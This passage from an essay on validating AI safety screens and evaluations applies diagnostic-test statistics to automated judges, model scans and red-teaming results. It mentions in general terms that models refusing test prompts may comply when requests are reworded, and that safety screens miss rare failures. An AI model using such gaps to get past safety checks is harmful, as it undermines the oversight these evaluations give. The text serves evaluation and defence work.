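2. Use an independent reference standard. The people or programs that supply the true labels shouldn't see the score or share its inputs. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) did this for a judge of medical answers by having three physicians grade answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Labels from another language model are riskier. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulates a classifier with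 80% sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative cases it passes), tested against labels with 90% of each, when 30% of cases are positive. Its measured sensitivity could be as low as 62% if the two make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, we calculate that it could be 91%. (The paper's best case is 81.6%, but that number matches the positive predictive value.)

3. Fix the threshold in advance. Choosing it to maximise accuracy on the test data tends to exaggerate that accuracy, as *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* warn. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at the lowest score of any known harmful case, which guarantees no misses on those cases but doesn't guarantee it on new ones.

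4. Measure sensitivity and the false positive rate, with intervals, on untouched cases from the intended substrate. Pepe and colleagues recommend choosing the worst acceptable value of each beforehand and approving the test only if the data rule out anything worse on both. *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker* (2008) adds that researchers should collect the samples before anyone knows the outcomes.

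5. Report results by subgroup. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of 128 responses, all six medical models answered competently in English, but the smaller ones did not do so reliably in Hausa. A screen can have the same problem, and one overall error rate would hide it. Pepe and colleagues note that some groups may need their own thresholds.

6. Beat a trivial baseline. At the same false positive rate, the score should catch more unsafe cases than the length of the text or a keyword search does. For a forecast about a new model, the baseline is the previous model's failure rate.

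7. Have a confirmatory check for flagged cases. When unsafe cases are rare, most flags are wrong, so the team needs a better test and enough capacity to run it. If it blocks cases without checking them, the false positive rate has to be low enough to justify that.

8. Grade a random sample of unflagged cases. Pepe and colleagues point out that a programme that investigates only positives can't learn its own sensitivity.

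9. Write down what triggers revalidation. A new model version, language or judge should do so, and so should a published attack or an unexplained change in the share of cases flagged.

The eighth condition takes more work to meet than it seems. In the chat service example, the screen flagged 526 of 10,000 conversations, and 31 of those were unsafe. If the service graded 500 of the 9,474 unflagged conversations and found them all harmless, up to 0.6% of the unflagged conversations, or about 57, could still be unsafe. The sample would therefore show only that the screen's sensitivity is at least 35%. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, and weighting the results to correct for it, would usually give a better estimate for the same amount of grading.

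### How many unsafe cases a test needs

A screen with sensitivity S catches all of n independent unsafe cases with probability Sⁿ. If S is 90%, the chance of catching 29 out of 29 is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A screen that does so therefore has a sensitivity of at least 90%, at 95% confidence. The general formula for a test with no misses is:

n ≥ log(0.05)/log(S)

For a sensitivity of 95%, n is 59. The table also shows our calculations for tests with one or two misses.

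| Misses | Unsafe cases needed to show 90% sensitivity | Unsafe cases needed to show 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The team has to choose the number of cases before starting. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

These are minimums, and a good screen will often fail such a small test. A screen with a true sensitivity of 95% would catch all 29 unsafe cases only 23% of the time. The team would need roughly 180 unsafe cases to have an 80% chance of showing that this screen's sensitivity exceeds 90%.

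The same formula applies to false alarms. A screen that flags none of 299 safe cases has a false positive rate below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 safe cases, again with none flagged.

Unsafe cases may be harder to collect than safe ones. If 1% of conversations are unsafe, the service would have to grade about 2,900 to find 29. It can grade fewer by looking where unsafe conversations are more common, such as among user complaints. But it must not use the score to find them, because the test would then leave out the unsafe conversations that the score misses. The study of medical answers followed this rule. To measure the judge's sensitivity, its researchers built a set with extra positive cases without looking at the judge's labels.

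All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a team writes ten harmful requests and words each one six ways. If the screen catches one version, it will probably catch the others, so the 60 prompts provide much less information than 60 separate requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this by applying the formula given earlier for related results to each group of reworded prompts. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 prompts provide as much information as about 17 independent ones, and catching all of them would support a sensitivity of about 84%, not 95%. Kaur warns that using the corrected number in formulas like these gives only an approximation.

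For the same reason, results on related models are weaker evidence. A scanner that caught 29 versions of Llama, all abliterated with the same procedure, might still miss DarkIdol.

Scores based on several responses per prompt also need care. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many were harmful. The report therefore gives a failure rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

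### Failures too rare to test for

When a company tests a model scan, its reference standard is usually a full evaluation of each model, and that evaluation may miss rare failures. Kaur calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful answers to n prompts, should change someone's mind. Suppose the model's harm rate is either p or a lower rate, rp. A clean result multiplies the odds that the higher rate is the true one by:

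[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, this is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% chance. To divide the odds by K, the evaluation needs about:

n = log(K)/[p(1 − r)]

(The logarithms here are natural ones.) How large K should be depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, K should be 100. Kaur's figures for r = 0.5 are:

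| What a clean result would do | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Rule out the higher rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds for failures rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

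Kaur compared eight public test suites with these numbers. Seven are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would still give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 1 in 174, and Kaur suggests that companies publish this bound.

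Comparing two models is harder. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting it. These figures are generous, because the largest suite consists of multiple-choice questions and doesn't try to get harmful answers, as Kaur acknowledges.

The paper also says, correctly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, but this is easy to misread because both results can support the same conclusion. In its main example, 520 prompts would produce about five failures at a 1% failure rate and about three at 0.5%. Seeing only one failure therefore favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does.

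Skilled red-teaming can do much better than a list of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, since 0.1/0.9 is 1/9. If it would instead break acceptable models 85% of the time, a failure reduces the odds by only a third. An attack success rate means little without the corresponding rate on acceptable models. To estimate the rate on unsafe models, the red team has to try its methods on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that companies almost never report doing this. The campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it uses, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

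Two other problems remain however many prompts are tested. The first is that test prompts may differ from real ones. Using two measures of text similarity, Kaur found that prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench were over three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries. If a test omits the kind of request that causes harm, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often such requests cause harm in use. Kaur compared the test sets only with ordinary queries, so they might still resemble real attacks, but nobody has published a large collection of those.

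The second gap is between refusing particular wordings and reliably avoiding the harm. A model can refuse every prompt in a test but comply when someone rewrites the same request in the past tense or another language. Kaur recommends reporting how consistently the model responds to reworded prompts and how well it withstands kinds of attack that its developers held back for testing.

### How the bar moves with the use

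Whether an 80% sensitivity is good enough depends on what the screen is for. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to work this out. The team first decides how many unnecessary checks it would accept in order to catch one unsafe case. If the answer is 19, it should check any case with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being unsafe, so its *threshold probability*, t, is 5%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, then define:

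net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t)

The result is measured in unsafe cases caught, minus a penalty for false alarms. A decision curve plots this result over a range of t values, alongside the results of checking everything and checking nothing.

Of the company's 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe. Its scan flags 80 of the unsafe models and 90 of the safe ones, and passes the other 20 unsafe models and 810 safe ones.

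Suppose first that the company has time to evaluate 170 models and uses the scan only to choose which ones. It finds 80 unsafe models, while a random 170 would include 17. Both methods require the same number of evaluations, so the scan has the higher net benefit whatever the value of t. Almost any score that ranks models better than chance would help in this case.

Now suppose that a flag triggers a full evaluation, and that a later check would probably catch an unsafe model that the scan missed. The company accepts 19 unnecessary evaluations per unsafe model found. The scan's net benefit is 80 − 90/19, or about 75 unsafe models. Evaluating all 1,000 models gives 100 − 900/19, or about 53, and evaluating none gives zero, so the scan is the best option.

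Finally, suppose there is no later check, so a model that passes the scan goes straight into the product. The company now considers one missed model as bad as 199 unnecessary evaluations, so t is 0.5%. The scan's net benefit is about 80, compared with 95 for evaluating every model, so the company shouldn't use the scan to clear models.

According to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026), a screen is better than checking nothing if the unsafe share of flagged cases is above t, and better than checking everything if the unsafe share of unflagged cases is below t. For this scan the two shares are 47% and 2.4%, so it is the best of the three options whenever t is between 2.4% and 47%.

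The company can also use the shortcut to work out how much evidence to ask for. If the false positive rate stays at 10%, the scan needs a sensitivity of only about 57% to be worth using as a trigger, and catching 6 out of 6 independent unsafe models would be enough to show it. To be used for clearing models, the scan needs a sensitivity of about 96%, which would require catching 74 out of 74 such models.

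Whether a scan can be used to clear models also depends on the prevalence of unsafe ones. If only 1% of the models were unsafe, about 0.2% of those that passed would be unsafe, and the company could reasonably use the same scan to clear them. But it would first have to evaluate a random sample of models to know that the prevalence was that low.

In *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues similarly use net benefit to set targets for new medical tests. They add that a test meeting its target still needs a study of whether using it improves outcomes.

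### When full validation is out of reach

A team about to launch a service could object that nobody will meet nine conditions in time, so demanding them will leave it with no screen, when even a poor filter stops some harmful answers. An example from Vickers and colleagues partly supports this objection. If one bus route takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, you should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because you have to get home somehow. A team that has to launch is in a similar position, and waiting for better evidence has drawbacks too.

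I think the objection is right about low-stakes uses. A team that only wants to decide which conversations to read first needs a clear definition of what it's looking for and some evidence that the score ranks better than chance. For example, the automatic pass in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* gave high priority to all seven results in which a model had broken the rules, in a pilot with 54 results. Even if the cases were independent, seven out of seven is only enough evidence for a sensitivity of at least about 65%. That is enough to choose a reading order, but not to skip the results that weren't given high priority.

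The UK NSC also adjusts its evidence requirements for screening to the circumstances. Its *Evidence review criteria* set slightly different thresholds for high-risk groups than for the whole population, because randomised trials in those groups may be unethical or impractical. The committee still expects trials where they are feasible, and its *Criteria for a targeted screening programme* require accuracy studies in the population that will take the test.

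The objection that a poor filter is better than nothing is weaker when the filter replaces another check. It holds only if the team would otherwise have had no check and the false alarms do no more harm than the filter prevents. If the team cuts back on red-teaming because it has a filter, users may end up less safe. UK NSC (2026) makes the general point that screening has to do more good than harm overall, not just for the people it helps.

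A team can't meet the fourth condition for very rare disasters, because it will never find enough real cases to measure sensitivity. It can still run a filter as an extra layer, test it with red-teamers and on models known to be unsafe, and base the launch decision on other evidence.

For more common failures, a team can collect the missing evidence after launch. It can run the screen in shadow mode, keep its existing checks, and grade the flagged cases along with a random sample of the rest. At first, it might use the score only to order the review queue. Once it has graded enough unsafe cases to choose a threshold and test it on new ones, it can let the screen trigger a second check. It should stop checking unflagged cases only if the screen meets the much stricter standard for clearing them.
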